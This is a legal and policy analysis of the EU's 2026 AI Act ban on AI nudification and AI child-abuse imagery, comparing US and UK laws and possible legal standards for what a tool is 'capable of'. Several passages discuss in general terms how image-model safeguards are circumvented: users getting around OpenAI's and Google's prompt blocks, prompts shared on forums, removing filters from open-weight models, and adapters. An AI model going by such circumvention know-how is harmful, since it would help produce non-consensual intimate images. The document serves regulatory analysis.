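The list of prohibited practices in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act did not mention sexual images when the Act became law in 2024. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026), an explainer for the German news site netzpolitik.org, traces the later ban to an initiative by members of the European Parliament. Nudification apps had been spreading for years and caused repeated scandals, but the Grok scandal at the start of 2026, which involved images of children as well as adults, drew the most public attention. Because Grok is a general-purpose system, a rule aimed only at specialised apps would not have covered it.

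Lawmakers added the ban to the Digital Omnibus on AI, a bill meant to simplify the AI Act and postpone its rules for "high-risk" systems. Those rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, so any controversial addition risked delaying the bill until after they took effect.

Spain proposed the ban in the Council, where the national governments negotiate. The Council of the European Union's *(Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), a working paper, collects governments' comments from February. Belgium supported the aim but did not want the ban to delay the bill, and was waiting for the Council's lawyers to assess whether it belonged in the bill. Finland objected to any addition, such as a new prohibited practice, that would push adoption closer to August. Slovenia backed Spain but warned against duplicating existing EU law. Ireland wanted to prohibit systems that "enable the generation" of abusive sexual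 images, with careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences.

Taken literally, "enable" would cover almost every capable image model. The enacted text is narrower and also addresses Slovenia's concern. Under its preamble, prosecutors may keep using criminal law, but member states must still respect the rule that nobody may be punished twice for the same conduct. The comments alone do not prove that these governments caused the changes.

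Parliament voted on the bill on 16 June, according to Clubic's *Loi sur l'IA* (2026), a French news report that called the ban and the relief for businesses the bill's two main measures. The regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. Companies had until 2 December to adapt their systems to the ban.

### Which images the EU ban covers

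The ban has two parts, points (ba) and (bb) of Article 5(1). Each applies to placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service and using it.

Point (ba) concerns realistic images, videos, audio or similar material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows that person in sexually explicit activity, without their consent. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous, explicit and "for that generation or manipulation". Posing nude for a photographer therefore does not count as consent to an AI-made nude.

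Recital 12 explains these terms. A recital is a numbered paragraph in the preamble of an EU law. Courts use recitals to interpret the law's articles, but a recital cannot override an article. Intimate parts include the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. The person has to look realistic but the scene does not, so a lifelike nude of a politician standing on the moon counts. The body need not match the person's real one, but cartoonish or physically impossible bodies do not count.

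The European Union's ban does not cover pictures of people who are not identifiable, or partly nude pictures that show neither intimate parts nor explicit activity. An editor that could only put a colleague into swimwear would be lawful under this provision, even if the result is humiliating. Virtual fitting rooms and medical simulations are lawful if intimate parts stay hidden or the person consents. Doctors may also use such tools on a patient who cannot consent, for instance in an emergency.

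A business may specialise in AI nudes of consenting adults, but under Recital 12 it should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. Having the user tick a box on that person's behalf would probably not be enough.

Paragraph 1b adds an exception for editing material that is already intimate. Changing the background or brightness of a nude photograph is not "manipulation" under the ban, because it neither exposes more of the body nor changes the nature of a sexual act. The exception applies however the user got the photograph, even if it was stolen, although other laws may apply.

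Point (bb) covers CSAM, as defined in a 2011 directive on child sexual abuse. It applies regardless of consent and does not require an identifiable child, and recital 11 includes wholly synthetic material. The only exception is where national law recognises a defence, such as for police investigations and some testing of safeguards.

### When a provider breaks the EU ban

By themselves, points (ba) and (bb) would apply to any system that generates such material even once. Paragraph 1a narrows them by specifying two ways they can be breached.

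The first route to a breach is the system's intended purpose, which the AI Act defines as the use the provider intends, including what it specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A one-click undressing app (case A) breaches the ban by this route. A regulator does not have to measure how often the app succeeds, and the operator cannot defend itself by pointing to a filter.

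The second route applies to systems with other purposes, such as the general image editor in case B. A regulator has to establish all of the following:

1. The forbidden output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions. The regulation does not define "reproducible". One freak result that nobody can obtain again presumably does not qualify, but the text gives no minimum success rate.

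2. Users can get the output without "significant technical modification" of the system. Rewording a prompt modifies nothing. Retraining the model on new pictures is a much stronger candidate, and there are many possibilities in between.

3. The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. These have to do two things: reliably prevent the output, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and correct misuse that the provider observes or that others report. A provider with an excellent filter can therefore still break the law if it ignores complaints.

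To be adequate under Recital 12, preventive measures must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. A provider therefore needs evidence that its measures work, even if they match what competitors do. The state of the art also changes, so a system that complied in December 2026 could fall short a year later even if nobody had altered it.

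The recital is more lenient than the article, since safeguards that "sufficiently reduce" a likelihood may still fail sometimes, whereas "reliably prevent" suggests that they almost never do. The difference matters for mainstream products. Köver notes that OpenAI and Google block prompts asking for a person to appear nude, but that users can get around the blocks. Under Recital 12, providers must plan for foreseeable circumvention that needs no significant technical modification, so neither company can blame users alone when a well-known trick of this kind works.

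What is reasonable also depends on the system and, under recital 12, on how the provider released it, including as open source. A provider that keeps control through a website or platform could be expected to track and report misuse, within the limits of privacy law. The recital lists safeguards only as examples of what a provider "could" do, so none is compulsory and no combination guarantees compliance.

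Building a capable model is not itself an offence, even though the second route mentions "training" and "capabilities". Under recital 12, providers remain free to develop the capability, and they can keep a model in the laboratory while they work on the safeguards. On Köver's reading, if a company releases a general system too early, the ban applies only to the part that generates the forbidden material. A chatbot could then keep answering questions after losing its image tool.

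### Users and deployers

A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such images. The ban then applies whether the system had poor safeguards, the deployer evaded good ones or the system was otherwise lawful. A deployer who produces such an image by accident does not break the ban. A deployer who uses a poorly protected system for innocent work does not break it either, because the provider is responsible for the missing safeguards.

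A teenager who uses AI at home to turn a classmate's photograph into a nude image is probably not a deployer under the AI Act. The Act's definition excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional activity, and the 2026 regulation did not change it. Such cases fall under national criminal law. A 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise publicly sharing sexual deepfakes, where this is likely to cause serious harm, by June 2027.

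### Fines in the EU

As Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, the maximum fine depends on the size of the company. For most companies, it is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, which in EU law have fewer than 250 staff and limited turnover or assets, it is whichever is lower. "Small mid-cap" companies, the next size up, get the lower maximum for some breaches of the AI Act but not for this one.

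| Provider | Annual turnover | 7% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small enterprise | €1 million | €70,000 | €70,000 |
| Medium-sized enterprise | €40 million | €2.8 million | €2.8 million |
| Small mid-cap company | €100 million | €7 million | €35 million |
| Large company | €10 billion | €700 million | €700 million |

The lower figure protects start-ups from a ruinous fine for a weak filter. It also protects the operator of an undressing website, who would risk a fine of at most €70,000 on a turnover of €1 million. An order to withdraw the product could matter more to such an operator than the fine. Member states may also set criminal penalties.

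### The Commission's draft guidelines

On the day the ban began to apply, the European Commission published draft guidelines on it and invited comments until 8 January 2027. According to its press release, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, the draft guidelines explain how the two prohibitions apply and complement the Commission's existing guidelines on the other practices in Article 5.

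Providers therefore had to comply before the Commission had settled its interpretation. They had known the wording since July, but much of the second route depends on terms that the regulation leaves open, such as "reproducible" and "significant technical modification". Even the final guidelines will not bind the courts, but regulators are likely to follow them, and a company that has followed them will have a good argument that its safeguards were reasonable.

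### Who enforces the EU ban

Responsibility is split between national market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale in their country, and the AI Office, a part of the Commission. The AI Office has exclusive responsibility when the same company or corporate group developed both the AI system and the general-purpose model inside it, or when the system is, or is part of, a very large online platform or search engine. Grok on X appears to meet both conditions.

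National authorities handle most other cases, including the typical undressing app, whose operator has put a simple website on top of someone else's model. The authorities with the least money and staff therefore get the cases where the breaches are clearest and the defendants are hardest to track down.

A national authority can ask the AI Office to act on a system within the Office's remit. The Office then has up to four months to announce that it will act or give reasons for declining. If the system is part of a very large platform, the Commission starts with the risk assessments and audits that the platform must carry out under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The AI Office can still investigate a breach of the AI Act afterwards. But officials may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees, so they could have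 to collect the same evidence twice.

Many governments missed the 2 August 2025 deadline to designate their authorities. In March 2026 the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found only eight of the 27 member states on the Commission's list of national contact points.

Germany's Federal Network Agency, the Bundesnetzagentur, took over supervision on 29 July, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*. It also became the country's central complaints body for the AI Act. Köver reports, citing the newspaper Tagesspiegel, that the agency received more than 40 new staff positions for its tasks under the Act, and that the new ban is a small part of those tasks. Denmark had still not named a supervisor in early August, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026).

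The Commission can take a government that misses the deadline to court through an infringement procedure, according to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*. In its comments on the omnibus, Ireland asked the Council to consider extending the deadline, as Germany had suggested, or else allowing a pause before any infringement proceedings.

According to the Commission, individuals and organisations can ask a court to enforce the ban without waiting for a regulator. The AI Office also has an online complaint form for systems within its remit. To sue, a victim still has to find the defendant, which is often the hardest part with anonymous websites.

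### Minnesota's ban

Minnesota's statute defines "nudify" as altering or generating an image or video so that it shows an intimate part that was absent from an original, unaltered image of an identifiable individual. The result must be so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the intimate part belongs to that individual. A person can be identifiable from the image itself or from personal information displayed with it, such as a name in a caption.

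Minnesota's definition is broader than the EU's in some ways. It takes the meaning of "intimate part" from the state's criminal code, which includes the groin and inner thigh, so a realistic edit that replaces a woman's trousers with a swimsuit could count in Minnesota but not in the EU. The definition is narrower in other ways, because it does not cover audio, explicit scenes that expose no intimate part, or depictions of children who do not exist, since they are not identifiable individuals.

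The main prohibition bars anyone who owns or controls a service from letting users nudify images with it or nudifying images for them. The statute does not mention the owner's intent or knowledge, and it has no exception for owners with adequate safeguards. A provider might argue that it does not "allow" what its filters are built to stop, but nothing else in the text supports that argument. xAI has challenged the law in federal court.

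Minnesota's ban also has no exception for consent. A person cannot lawfully get an AI-made nude of himself from a one-click service there, and a medical simulation would need to qualify under the exemption for technical skill.

That exemption covers any service that "requires the technical skill of a user to nudify an image or video". The statute defines technical skill as the "substantial application of individualized technological or artistic skill and judgment" by a human who directs, shapes or controls the output. Traditional photo-editing software qualifies because the user has to paint a convincing nude by hand, but a tool that generates one at the press of a button does not. Many products now include both manual brushes and a generator, and the statute does not make clear whether the exemption applies to the whole product or to each function separately.

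It is also unclear whether skilled prompting counts as technical skill under the exemption. If an image editor's filters are so good that only a determined expert can get a nude out of it, its provider could argue that the service now "requires" technical skill and is therefore exempt. It is at least as natural to read the exemption as excluding this kind of skill, since evading a filter is a different activity from shaping a picture.

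A separate clause forbids anyone to advertise or promote a service that nudifies images. The EU's ban has no equivalent.

The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 each time someone unlawfully opens, downloads or uses the service. The statute sets no minimum. Penalties for a thousand unlawful uses could in theory total $500 million, whatever the size of the company. The state must spend the proceeds on services for victims of crime.

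People shown in nudified images can also sue. A court may award them up to three times their actual losses, including for mental anguish, plus punitive damages and legal fees. It may also order the defendant to stop. Minnesota's courts can hear the case if either side lives in the state, so a resident can sue a company based elsewhere. The statute does not change Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from liability for content that others provide, and it does not settle whether Section 230 protects a service that generates the image itself.

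### Britain, Texas, Tennessee and California

The United Kingdom first targeted tools for making CSAM, with an offence that England and Wales adopted in 2026 through the Crime and Policing Bill. As introduced in 2025, the bill made it a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator", with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The term covered any program or electronic information made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. This can include a model file or an adapter, but only if someone made or adapted it for that purpose. In December 2025 the government promised a similar offence for nudification tools. In January 2026, during the outcry over Grok, ministers said they would add it to the same bill and aim it at companies that supply tools designed to make intimate images without consent.

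Texas's "sole intent" rule is part of the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026. The rule covers AI systems for making CSAM and unlawful sexual deepfakes of adults. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and must first give a company 60 days to fix the problem. Penalties can reach $200,000 per violation. The Act also protects a developer when someone else uses its system in a prohibited way, so the rule is even less likely to apply to a general-purpose product. A separate clause, on chatbots that describe sexual conduct while imitating a child, requires only that the developer acted intentionally.

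Tennessee's offence, a felony since July 2025, covers technology "specifically designed" to create AI-generated CSAM. It has no "sole intent" requirement, so a second, innocent function would not automatically defeat the charge, but prosecutors still have to prove what the designer intended.

California targeted the businesses that nudification sites depend on. Assembly Bill 621, in force since January 2026, allows victims to sue anyone who knowingly facilitates, or recklessly aids, the creation or disclosure of sexual deepfakes. A company that provides services such as hosting to a deepfake pornography site risks liability if it continues for more than 30 days after receiving evidence of what the site does. Damages can reach $250,000 if the defendant acted with malice. This approach resembles the knowledge standard that the Ninth Circuit applied to Napster, but adds a fixed deadline for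 the company to act. It also gives victims less need to find the site's operator.

### Enforcement so far

The Commission took its first step on 2 December, under the Digital Services Act (DSA) rather than the ban. It formally asked Apple and Google for information about nudification apps in their app stores, and sent similar requests to Meta and to Google's search service. It wants to know whether these companies have properly assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence, and what they are doing to stop users, including minors, from downloading illegal apps. App stores are often the main way people reach these apps, and search engines are another.

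Starting with app stores was sensible because the Commission can easily contact Apple and Google, and removing an app from a store cuts off many users at once. However, a request for information is only a preliminary step, and it does not address websites that people reach through links.

Such links are common. Shultz and colleagues audited the European Parliament's members and found 22 of them on what they call gateway sites, which place a link to a nudification tool next to a politician's biography, portrait or social media accounts. The owner of such a site may never have supplied an AI system, in which case the EU's ban does not obviously apply. Shultz and colleagues want the EU to extend its rules to these sites and to impose duties on payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars, as well as app stores.

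Minnesota's advertising clause is broad enough to cover a gateway page. But the state had only two months to use its law before the appeals court suspended it.

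## Choosing a standard for "capable of"

A ban on every AI system "capable of" making a forbidden picture, with no further condition, would cover almost any modern image generator. A drafter therefore has to add a condition. Here are six possibilities, roughly from narrowest to broadest:

1. Design: the maker built the system solely or primarily for the forbidden output.
2. Marketing: the seller offers it for that use.
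3. No lawful use: the system has no substantial lawful use.
4. Ease: an ordinary user can get the forbidden output without technical skill.
5. Safeguards: the forbidden output is foreseeable and reproducible, and adequate safeguards are missing.
6. Modification: the system could produce the forbidden output after somebody alters it.

The design and marketing standards are purpose rules, and the other four are capability rules. The order is only approximate, because a system can fail a narrow standard and pass a broader one. For example, an ordinary photo editor whose owner advertises it for undressing people fails the marketing standard but might pass the safeguards standard if its filters work.

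Legislatures have used several of these conditions in laws on drug pipes, hacking software and devices that break copy protection. Honest people also used many of these tools, so the laws give some idea of how each condition burdens them.

### Built for the forbidden output

Under the design standard, the prosecution has to prove what the maker was trying to build. It can use the product itself as evidence, such as a model trained on matched pairs of clothed and nude photographs, with an interface that only offers undressing. It also matters whether the standard says "solely" or "primarily". If an undressing app also corrects red eyes, its maker can deny having built it solely for abuse, but a court could still find that abuse was its primary purpose.

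Germany adopted a design standard for hacking tools. Section 202c of its criminal code, in force since August 2007, punishes anyone who prepares a computer break-in by making, obtaining or distributing programs whose purpose is to commit one. The section implements the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, which covers programs "designed or adapted primarily" for such offences. Stuckenberg, a criminal lawyer advising the German parliament on the bill, warned that people can commit these crimes with harmless everyday programs, so the law must not cover a program merely because it can be used for crime.

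Three people who feared prosecution filed complaints with Germany's Constitutional Court. One had run a company that tested its clients' networks by trying to break into them. Another was a computing professor in Berlin who gave his students tools such as nmap, which gathers information about a computer on a network. He assumed that a few students misused these tools, and had heard reports of it. The third used versions of the Linux operating system that included similar programs.

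In *2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), the Bundesverfassungsgericht declined to take up the complaints because none of the three complainants was at risk of prosecution. It reasoned that a purpose is something a person wants to achieve, whereas suitability is only a property of the tool. A program is therefore not covered merely because it is especially suitable for break-ins. The developer must have intended it for crime. That intention must also be visible from outside, either in the program itself or in sales and advertising clearly aimed at illegal use, and nmap met neither requirement.

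The testing company also collected real malware from hacker forums, and the judges agreed that this could fall under the ban. But the company used it with its clients' permission, so it was not preparing a crime. Someone who posted the same malware openly on the internet and accepted that some visitors would misuse it could be convicted. Under a rule of this kind, a laboratory that builds a nudification model to test a detector could use the model internally but would risk conviction by publishing it.

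The ruling protected security professionals on paper, but they remained worried. An amendment tabled in a Bundestag commission of inquiry (2013) still mentioned uncertainty in security firms and universities. Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues (2026), in *Reform des Computerstrafrechts*, a paper for the German Informatics Society, write that volunteers who find security flaws fear prosecution, so many report the flaws through a government agency or a hackers' association rather than directly to the company. Rudl (2026), in *Raus aus der Grauzone*, notes that successive governments have promised reform without delivering it.

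It is hard to say how much of this fear comes from the tool ban in Section 202c. Petersen and colleagues and Rudl describe researchers who got into trouble for gaining access to other people's data, which is a separate offence. The ban probably adds to the unease, but repealing it would not have helped these researchers.

For AI, the main weakness of the design standard is that it misses the general image editor (case B). A prosecutor would struggle to show that xAI built Grok's image tool primarily to undress people. The standard rarely catches anyone by mistake, except researchers and investigators who build an abusive tool to study it. The Budapest Convention protects them with a clause on authorised testing.

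### Marketed for it, or useful for little else

Advertisements, menu labels and price lists are the main evidence under the marketing standard, and a regulator can collect them without examining the model. The standard seldom catches honest sellers, but a firm that sells attack software for authorised tests would have to word its advertising carefully. A seller can also evade the standard by not advertising and leaving the promotion to users on forums.

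The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) deals with silent sellers by making several standards alternatives. According to the text in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 12*, nobody may make, import or supply a tool for getting around copy protection if any one of three things is true:

- its maker designed or produced it primarily for that purpose;
- it has "only limited commercially significant purpose or use" apart from that;
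- the supplier, or somebody working with the supplier and with the supplier's knowledge, markets it for that purpose.

The middle test is a version of the no-lawful-use standard. It requires evidence about what else the product does and how much those other uses matter, but not about anyone's intentions. German law has a similar rule for counterfeiting equipment. Legal commentators cited by the Bundesverfassungsgericht read it as covering only equipment that has no use except forgery, so on their reading a good colour copier is lawful.

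How far such a test reaches depends on which uses count as lawful. Under the DMCA, getting around technical protection does not count, even when a person does it for a lawful reason. In 2004 a federal court in California ruled against 321 Studios, which sold software for copying DVDs. The company argued that its customers could make lawful back-up copies, but the court held that what customers did later was irrelevant to whether the software was legal. Nudification bans raise the same issue. If a ban covers any realistic nude edit, as in Minnesota, customers who make nude edits of pictures of themselves do not help the app's defence. If it covers only edits made without consent, as in the EU, such customers might help, provided they exist.

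The DMCA also shows that an exemption for honest users does little good unless someone is allowed to supply the tools they need. A library may get around a work's protection to decide whether to buy it, but this exemption does not cover anyone who supplies the necessary tool. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt more groups of users but, as Smith explained in testimony to the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee, cannot exempt suppliers. People who can't write their own software may therefore have a right they cannot use. The statute does let security testers make and distribute tools for authorised testing, and it lets encryption researchers share theirs with collaborators.

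When the U.S. Copyright Office reviewed Section 1201, some commenters asked it to let third parties help with lawful circumvention. The Office recommended keeping the law's basic structure but widening the exemptions for security and encryption research, according to its *Copyright Office Releases Report on Section 1201*. A drafter who exempts authorised testing of image generators should also cover whoever supplies the test tools.

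The no-lawful-use standard does not cover the general editor or the open-weight model (case C), because both have lawful uses, as the video recorder did in *Sony*. An undressing app can also fall outside the standard if its operator adds enough harmless functions. The legitimate products most at risk of being covered are new ones, which have no record of lawful use yet, and free ones, if the statute counts only "commercially significant" uses.

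### What buyers are likely to do

Other laws consider how people will probably use a tool. Section 3A of Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it a crime to supply any "article" while believing that it is "likely to be used" for a computer offence. The section also makes it a separate crime to make or supply an article intending it for that use. Both crimes carry a maximum sentence of two years in prison.

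Parliament did not define "likely". The Home Office had suggested during the debates that it would mean a 50% chance, but the guidance for prosecutors contained no such figure. *Hacking tool guidance finally appears*, a post on the security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, criticized this omission and pointed out that attackers and defenders both use almost every hacking tool, including nmap and the programming language Perl.

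The Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act* guidance gives prosecutors five questions rather than a percentage. Did the maker develop the article primarily, deliberately and solely for an offence? Is it widely sold through legitimate channels? Do many people use it for legitimate purposes? Does it have a substantial installed base? How does its use in the offence compare with its original purpose? Prosecutors should also consider what thought the supplier gave to who would use it, for example whether the supplier sent it to a vetted list of security professionals or posted it openly. The supplier must have believed, not merely suspected, that criminal use was likely.

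These questions suit established commercial software, but much security software is free, and a new tool has no installed base, however useful it may become. Virus Bulletin's *Guidelines issued for UK hacker tool ban* (2008) reported that many in the industry feared for valuable research tools. One reader of the Light Blue Touchpaper post wrote that his organisation had already taken down its downloads page and would probably not restore it until the law was clearer. The prosecutors later updated their guidance, but the CyberUp Campaign was still dissatisfied, as it explained in *Updated prosecutorial guidance ‘does not provide certainty’* (2020).

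The people prosecuted under section 3A do not seem to be honest toolmakers. The guidance cites, for example, the conviction of Lewys Martin, who had also attacked the websites of two universities and a police force. This evidence is thin, but it suggests that the law affected honest toolmakers mostly by making them cautious rather than by convicting them.

The U.S. Supreme Court applied a likely-use standard in *Posters 'N' Things v. United States* (1994). An Iowa shop had sold pipes and other drug equipment, and federal law banned using the mail or interstate transport to sell items "primarily intended or designed for use" with illegal drugs. Justice Blackmun, who had written the dissent in *Sony* ten years earlier, held that "primarily intended" referred to an item's likely use, judged objectively, not to the seller's personal intent. But prosecutors also had to prove that the seller knew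 customers in general were likely to use the goods with drugs.

The statute let courts consider an item's instructions and advertising, how a shop displayed it and whether it had legitimate uses. An ordinary tobacconist could therefore go on selling pipes. The justices left open how the law would apply to a legitimate merchant who sold only scales, razor blades and mirrors, which drug users also buy. A general image editor is more like the scales than the pipe, so the decision doesn't help much with the hardest case.

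Likely use is a poor guide for AI products with many users, because it measures the share of use that is abusive, not the amount of abuse. Suppose people make 50 million pictures a month with a general editor, and one in 10,000 is an abusive nude. That is 5,000 abusive pictures a month, although 99.99% of the use is lawful. An undressing app that makes 1,000 pictures a month, 950 of them abusive, would fail any test of likely use while producing less than a fifth as many abusive pictures.

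### Easy for an ordinary user

Under the ease standard, which Minnesota adopted, a regulator has to show that somebody without special skill can get the forbidden picture. The maker's aims, the advertising and the share of lawful use don't matter.

There is good reason to consider how easy it is to get the output from a model. Just Security argues that a system which produces unlawful pictures from trivial prompts "collapses the distance between intent and harm". Faking a nude once took hours and some talent. A person can now do it on a passing impulse, so many more people will.

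How easy a model is to use depends on other people's software, which keeps improving. Suppose a developer releases an image model that is exempt because installing it takes skill. Six months later, a stranger publishes a free one-click installer, or a chatbot becomes able to write the installation commands. An ordinary user can now run the model, though its weights have not changed. The drafter has to decide whether the developer is then in breach, or only the author of the installer. Unless the law specifies this, the ban will cover more models each year as software improves, without any vote in the legislature.

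The standard also encourages awkward design. A provider could add a few fiddly steps and claim that its product requires skill, though the steps would hardly delay a determined abuser. Skill is also easy to confuse with heavy use of the technology, as Minnesota's official texts on the exemption show. The statute refers to the substantial application of a person's skill and judgment, but *Nudification technology* (Davis and Pampuch, 2026), a summary for the state's House of Representatives, at one point refers to "substantial application of the technology", which could involve no skill at all. The statute takes precedence over the summary.

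The ease standard does not cover tools for experts, even if experts use them to make abusive pictures for others. It also mistakenly covers simple products with lawful uses, such as an app for consenting adults, unless the legislature exempts them.

### Foreseeable output and missing safeguards

The safeguards standard is the main innovation in the EU ban. A regulator has to prove both that the system will predictably produce the forbidden output and that the provider did too little to stop it. Providers with adequate filters do not violate the ban, even if some abusive pictures get through.

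People who wanted the ban supported this limit, as did industry. In April 2026, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) argued for it in *Addition to the AI Act*, on behalf of the human rights organisation AlgorithmWatch. Because no provider can rule out every way around its safeguards, they wrote, the law should not ban systems whose safeguards users can bypass only with considerable effort. If someone builds an application on another company's model and removes the safeguards, they would hold that person responsible and apply the ban to the new system.

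The most likely mistake under this standard is punishing a small provider that installed a reasonable filter and did not notice that better ones had since been developed. A legislature can reduce that risk by naming the required safeguard. In the DMCA, Congress required new VHS recorders to respond to one specified copy-control technology, starting 18 months after the law took effect. It also barred manufacturers from redesigning compliant models to remove that response, but exempted second-hand and professional recorders. Elsewhere, the statute states that it does not generally require electronic products to respond to any particular protective measure.

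A manufacturer could find out whether a recorder was legal by testing it against that one technology before selling it. However, the requirement became useless once people stopped using analogue recorders. The EU's reference to the state of the art should last longer, but it gives a provider much less guidance on what to install today.

### Capable after modification

Under the modification standard, a regulator need only show that somebody could alter the system to produce the forbidden output. Nearly every capable open-weight image model meets this standard. A model that can draw realistic people has already learned most of what it needs to generate a nude of a particular person, and fine-tuning or an adapter can supply the rest.

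A standard that counts what a model could produce after modification has no natural limit. Image generators start as networks with random weights, so with enough training even a useless network "could" produce the forbidden picture. Text models raise the same problem, since fine-tuning on examples of attacks might turn a harmless programming assistant into one that helps intruders. A workable standard would have to limit the time, money, data or skill that the modification may take.

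Almost every open model fails the standard, which gives developers little reason to try to meet it. One company might remove sexual images from its training data and accept a worse model, while another removes nothing. If somebody can restore the missing ability to the first company's model, both companies have broken the rule. A developer's only safe choices are to keep the weights private or to release a model too weak to be worth altering.

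### The standards applied to the four cases

In the table, the forbidden output is a realistic nude of an identifiable adult who did not consent, and the rule applies to each product as its maker releases it.

| Standard | A: one-click undressing app | B: hosted editor with filters | C: open-weight image model | D: adapter for one real person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Banned | Allowed | Allowed | Contested |
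| Marketing | Banned | Allowed | Allowed | Contested |
| No lawful use | Banned | Allowed | Allowed | Contested |
| Ease | Banned | Contested | Contested | Contested |
| Safeguards | Banned | Contested | Contested | Contested |
| Modification | Banned | Contested | Banned | Banned |

All six standards ban the undressing app, so a legislature worried only about such apps can choose the design standard and avoid most of the difficulties.

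Whether the hosted editor meets the ease standard depends on how many attempts count. Suppose its filters let through 1% of attempts, each independent of the others. An ordinary user who tries once will almost certainly fail, but one who tries 20 times has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once. The result also depends on whether an ordinary user who pastes in a prompt from a forum counts as succeeding easily, since it may have taken an expert to find a prompt that defeats the filter.

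Under the safeguards standard, the same 1% might be acceptable or not, depending on the state of the art and how the provider reacts to abuse. Under the modification standard, the result depends on whose alterations count. The editor is lawful if only outsiders' alterations count, because outsiders cannot alter weights on the provider's computers. But the provider's own engineers could switch the filters off, so counting their alterations too would make the editor illegal, along with every other filtered system built on a capable model.

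The installer problem makes the open-weight model a contested case under the ease standard. Under the safeguards standard, much depends on whether removing the model's filter is a significant technical modification. If it isn't, the developer needs protection inside the weights, such as refusal training, and a court has to decide how difficult removing that protection must be.

Every standard except modification is hard to apply to the adapter. Its design shows little about the maker's aim, because an actor might commission an identical file, so a prosecutor would need the maker's messages or other evidence. Nude sample pictures on the page where the maker shares it would be enough to meet a marketing standard, but a name alone would not, and a file passed between friends has no marketing. It may be unclear whether the adapter has a substantial lawful use, even if the court considers this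 file alone and not adapters in general, because somebody could use it for clothed pictures or satire.

The ease standard gives no clear answer for the adapter because the file does nothing until somebody loads it on a model. Loading it takes some knowledge on a home computer but none on a website that does it automatically. The safeguards standard is also hard to apply. The adapter has no output filter of its own, its maker cannot monitor other people's computers, and whether it will foreseeably produce nudes depends on the model users choose. The modification standard bans the adapter because users can combine it with a model that draws nudes, but it also bans the actor's licensed file.

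### Model, system or file

Some of these answers change if the statute regulates models. The undressing app can escape the design standard because it often runs on a general-purpose model whose developer had ordinary aims. The hosted editor may do worse. If a regulator tests the bare model, the editor's filters on prompts and finished pictures don't count, although the public can't reach the model without them. The provider would then have to rely on data filtering and refusal training, even if the outside filters worked better.

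A rule on systems, such as the EU's, takes the filters and the interface into account, so it suits both the undressing app and the hosted editor. It is less suitable for products that are not complete systems. Weights published without an interface are only a model, and an adapter is only an addition to one. Someone who turns either into a usable app is clearly providing a system, but it is much less clear that the person who published the file is.

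A rule on files closes that gap. An "article" under section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act includes any program or data in electronic form, so equivalent wording for image generators would cover an adapter whether or not it produces pictures by itself. But as a reader of the Light Blue Touchpaper post pointed out, the definition also includes ordinary data with a possible criminal use, such as marketing lists of email addresses. Equivalent wording would likewise cover a folder of holiday photographs that someone uses to make an adapter. A file rule therefore needs a demanding mental element, such as the intention or belief that section 3A requires.

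A legislature could also regulate parts of a product. The DMCA covers any "component, or part thereof", and some German commentators hold that a program for counterfeiting must contain at least a separable module useful only for forgery. An image model's weights contain no such module, but its interface might, such as an "undress" button or a ready-made prompt. A rule on individual functions could ban the button without banning the rest of the editor, but it wouldn't cover users who type the same request themselves.

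### Purpose or safeguards

The best argument for a purpose standard is that developers know their own aims before release. They can't know what millions of strangers will try, or which installer somebody will write next year. This mattered in the German case, where the professor had heard that some students misused his tools. A law based on suitability would have forced him to stop teaching the subject or risk prosecution. Such a law could also leave flaws open to criminals by discouraging honest people from looking for them. The German Informatics Society would go further and adopt a use rule. Rudl quotes its proposal to punish people for using hacking tools to commit a forbidden act, but not for making or distributing them.

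The argument for a purpose standard is weaker for image generators than for hacking tools. A program like nmap runs the same scan for an administrator and an intruder, and has no way to detect which of them has permission. Nude images, by contrast, are usually recognisable. An image editor that blocks requests to undress people in uploaded photographs prevents some lawful uses, including those by consenting adults and some medical ones, but it can still edit holiday pictures and product shots. A purpose standard therefore gives up a protection that would inconvenience most honest users very little. It is better suited to text models that find flaws in software, because defenders and attackers want the same answer from them.

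Combining a capability standard with a safeguards duty puts the burden on the party that can reduce the harm at the lowest cost, and requires only reasonable measures. Unlike the ease and modification standards, this combination rewards a provider for building better protection. Just Security describes a similar approach based on product safety, in which regulators judge a model by its foreseeable harmful uses rather than its theoretical benefits.

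The main objection is that this standard leaves developers uncertain. "Adequate" may turn out to be as vague as "likely", a term for which British toolmakers wanted a percentage but were given five questions instead. A small developer who cannot predict what a regulator will accept may not release the product. A legislature can remove much of this uncertainty by setting a pass mark in advance and updating it as filters improve. Developers would then have some of the certainty that Congress gave the makers of video recorders. Regulators would need a reliable way to measure how often a system fails.

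## Testing a hosted system and judging its safeguards

An outside assessor of a hosted image editor can usually only send requests and look at the results, as a customer would. If the editor returns a forbidden picture, the assessor has proved that the system can produce it, but a refusal proves only that those requests failed on that day. Somebody else might succeed with different wording, and the provider might change the model the next week.

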